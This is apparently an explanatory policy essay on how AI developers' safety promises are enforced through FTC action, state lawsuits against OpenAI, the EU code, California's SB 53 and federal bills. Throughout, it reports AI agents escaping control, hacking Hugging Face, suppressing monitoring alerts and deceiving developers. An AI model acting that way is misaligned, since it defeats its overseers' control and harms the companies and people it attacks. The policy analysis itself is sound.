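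Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, at the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. There is no public sign that it has sued Anthropic or OpenAI since. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests then hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

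If the FTC won a case, it would get an order, often lasting 20 years, that might require outside audits or prompt reports of breaches. It usually could not fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it could seek penalties if the company broke the order. The FTC could therefore make a loose promise legally binding, but only on that company.

### California's case against OpenAI

States have similar consumer laws, and several have already sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued on October 14, and Texas also sued that month. These cases are mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. Idaho, for example, objects to OpenAI portraying ChatGPT as a tool that "puts safety first", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

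California's lawsuit of November 16 comes closest to enforcing a promise about how a company develops its models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company broke its own internal policies. It argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and missed signs that its agents had escaped.

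California's two main legal claims are that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or fraudulent under the state's business law and that it created a public nuisance, a legal category that covers dangers to the community at large. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

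No court has yet ruled on these claims. The opening of the complaint relies on OpenAI's own policies and its assurances to the public, and does not mention the White House or Seoul commitments. No court seems to have held a company liable yet for breaking a voluntary safety commitment to a government.

Deception law also makes a company that describes its safety practices in detail easier to sue than one that says little, because a detailed account gives regulators more statements to test. The attorney general cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts. As a result, other developers may decide to publish less. The nuisance claim is better in this respect, because it depends on the danger a company creates and would apply to a developer that had promised nothing.

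### Investors and contracts

Investors in private and listed companies can sue if the company misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. A developer that told investors it would never release a model without outside testing, and then released one without it, could face a claim if the release caused an expensive disaster. But courts tend to dismiss general statements such as "safety is our priority" as boasting that no investor relies on. US securities regulators have penalised firms for exaggerating their use of AI, but there is no well-known case over a frontier developer's safety pledge. Investors sue over lost money, so they would have little reason to act on a breach that endangered the public without lowering the share price.

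A contract is more direct because it names someone who can enforce it. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, finished negotiating with OpenAI over its restructuring plan and said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). One concession required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which calls the agreement binding.

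Bonta had this bargaining power because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. He could not demand the same from Google or Meta. The cover page of his 2026 lawsuit cites business and nuisance law rather than the agreement, so it is unclear how useful the agreement has been. Governments can put similar duties into purchasing contracts, but only for companies that want to sell to them.

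A private citizen in Hawaii has also tried to impose legal duties on OpenAI by suing it. The plaintiff wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company wanted the case dismissed on the grounds that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

### Europe's optional code

The European Union already imposes binding duties on frontier developers and has a voluntary code for meeting them. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

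The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way, and can expect more questions from the European Commission.

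Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The safety chapter contains many of the commitments companies made in Seoul, including a framework with risk thresholds set in advance. Mistral, which had published no such framework two years after promising one, therefore faces a similar request backed by law, at least for any model that poses systemic risk. But companies send these frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so the code could make companies more accountable to officials without making them more open to the public.

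The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or withdrawal under these powers was widely known by early December, when the Commission had held them for only four months.

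The Commission has a legal right to test a model, unlike the British and American institutes. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### California, New York and Illinois

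California became the first American state to make safety frameworks compulsory when its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law requires major developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in 2027.

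| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in training |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
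| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has gone further than SB 53 by requiring safety audits. An audit gives someone outside the company a reason to look for a breach before anything goes wrong.

California's penalties are small for large AI developers. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 3%. A public finding that a company had broken the law might cost it more than the fine, especially if it sells to businesses with compliance departments.

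The reporting deadlines look strict compared with the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but they apply only to incidents that the law covers. SB 53 covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, for example, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's servers but hurts nobody. That may help explain why California's claims against OpenAI rely on older state laws on business practices and nuisance, although the state could argue that the company also violated SB 53.

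An early dispute over SB 53 concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune).

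SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking rules they write themselves. A developer can reduce its legal risk by behaving more carefully or by promising less, and its lawyers may well recommend promising less. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its SB 53 framework, which may leave it freer to make ambitious promises but also gives the most ambitious ones less legal force.

Still, SB 53 improves on the Seoul commitments in two ways. It requires companies to publish a framework, which several Seoul signatories failed to do. It also lets the attorney general take a company to court for breaking its framework, whereas nobody had the authority to rule on PauseAI's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

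### Four federal proposals

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, but it has several competing drafts. The descriptions in this table come from news reports and law firms' summaries.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who could stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | The commerce secretary, by emergency order, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
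| American AI Security Act | Access for the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | The NSA, in effect, if the company has not carried out its recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutting systems down; incident reports within 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, safety plans, public reports, outside evaluators, incident reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

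The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the bills. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, and the Democrat Lori Trahan was among the original cosponsors. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The emergency power extends to a company's development and internal use of a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so it could reach models that most voluntary schemes miss.

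As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed a version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Her version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

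Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk. The bill would make the voluntary testing in Trump's June order compulsory and extend it to other weapons.

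The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has the largest penalties. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for a violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company offering such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

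Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, but the bill probably would not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The breach began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. The testing exclusion is sensible for a red team that makes a model misbehave in a sealed laboratory, because it has nothing to report. A better version would exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the laboratory.

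Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind it would apply only to developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly, and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours.

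The draft would make it hard for the government to stop a model. According to Baker Botts, officials would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to act, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

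Anthropic has an obvious motive for wanting these limits. In June the Commerce Department took the company's best models off the market with a letter that gave little explanation, whereas a judge would have asked for evidence. But the standard is so high that a court might have had to allow a model that had already broken into several companies, if the damage was well below $1 billion. Congress could keep the court's role and lower the threshold, or let officials suspend a model for a few days before a hearing.

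Other members of Congress want developers to pay for the damage instead. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll doesn't show how many wanted frontier models to be tested, since voters were also worried about electricity bills and local building projects.

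The new majorities make a federal law more likely, but Democrats can't pass one alone. They need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump, who prefers to let companies police themselves, could also veto a bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override the veto, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

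From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena companies without the president's agreement. Democrats have said they plan to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among other things, so Congress may obtain documents about the 2026 breaches well before it passes a law about them.

Democrats also lack an agreed plan. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House, wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House.

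The elections could also affect the states' lawsuits. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, which had all sued OpenAI under Republicans. The new attorneys general may continue the cases, but they will decide how hard to press them.

The sharpest disagreement may be over whether federal rules should replace state ones. Companies want to avoid following dozens of different laws, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said a federal standard would have to deal with the "patchwork". State officials fear ending up with less protection. In November 2025 a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A federal floor, which states could exceed, would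 still let state laws vary. But so far only a few states have laws on frontier AI, and those laws are fairly similar, so the burden on frontier AI companies is easy to exaggerate.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace government oversight of models that threaten national security. The simplest argument for mandatory testing is that the least careful developers are the least likely to volunteer. Under a voluntary scheme, officials learn most about the companies that cooperate and could learn nothing about a competitor with a more dangerous model.

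Opponents worry about delay. A 60-day review is a long time when companies release several major models a year, and hospitals and banks would also wait longer for tools that could help them find weaknesses in their own systems. The American AI Security Act limits the delay by allowing release if the government misses its deadline, but an understaffed agency would then let models through untested.

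The workload could be considerable. If five developers each released a covered model every two months, there would be 30 reviews a year. Two or three would be in progress at any time if each took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. Substantial modifications would add more. The NSA could probably manage this if Congress paid for the testers as well as requiring the tests.

Rules can also go out of date. Anthropic revised its scaling policy three times in April and May 2026, and no legislature works that fast. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker objection to a law that requires testing and lets an agency update the methods. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed roughly this in October. Under her framework, NIST would set the standards, and government and private testers would check models continuously.

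The government's expertise is uneven, but Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace officials. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide working on Cantwell's framework divided the work by subject. Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security experts, while a private group might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This makes more sense than sending everything to one agency, since the NSA, for example, knows a great deal about hacking but would need help to judge a model's advice on pathogens.

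Compulsory tests could also favour the largest companies, which can more easily hire the staff and absorb the delay. The bills include revenue and spending thresholds to prevent this, and Franklin says the FRONTIER Act would affect only a "handful of companies". But a threshold based on money can miss dangerous models. A company that released a powerful model as a free download might earn far less than $500 million from it, and so fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, even though nobody could shut down all the copies.

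A law would make competition among large developers fairer. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because less careful rivals might not pause. If every developer had to wait for the same review, a careful one would lose much less by waiting. A legal duty would also reduce the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another.

Capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, is a more serious worry. Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate the company itself, override some state laws and restrict the government's power to suspend its models. Outside evaluators under such a law might also go easy on developers that choose and pay them. Voluntary schemes carry a similar risk, because companies write their own promises. In a legislature, opponents can at least read the text and propose amendments.

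An administration could also abuse the power by finding the models of a company it dislikes dangerous and a rival's acceptable. The Fable episode showed that the government can already do something similar under export law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would make such treatment easier to challenge than it is now.

### Would testers lose cooperation?

British and American testers now get some help that would be hard to specify in a law. A statute can require a company to hand over a model more easily than it can make an engineer mention an odd result that the tester didn't ask about.

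California's experience gives some support to this worry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Yet OpenAI had voluntarily published a much more detailed report on the Hugging Face breach in August. Companies may write more freely in documents they control than in documents a prosecutor will use.

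But this compares publishing a report with answering an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit, and almost any company would be guarded when facing a lawsuit. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. The investigation also led OpenAI to admit to the attorney general's office, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Routine inspections of banks and nuclear plants would be a better guide to compulsory testing, because the inspectors return year after year and companies have reason to keep their trust.

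A legislature could also separate the agency that tests AI systems from the one that prosecutes companies. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator, which generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI law could similarly protect a company that reported a near miss within days and punish one that hid it. Victims would still need the right to sue, or companies could use the protection to avoid responsibility for real damage.

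If testers had a legal right of access instead of depending on companies' invitations, they could publish embarrassing results without risking their access to the next model. The public might then learn more, even if companies told the testers slightly less.

If the law required companies to cooperate, testers would probably lose some informal help but learn more about companies that now offer little or nothing. They would lose less if the law set only a minimum, such as 30 days to test a model without safeguards, and left testers and companies free to agree on more. Companies would still have reason to offer more, since they have used testers' findings to fix their safeguards.

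If Congress made an NSA review compulsory without saying that companies may share models with allied governments during the review, foreign testers could routinely face delays like the British institute's in September.
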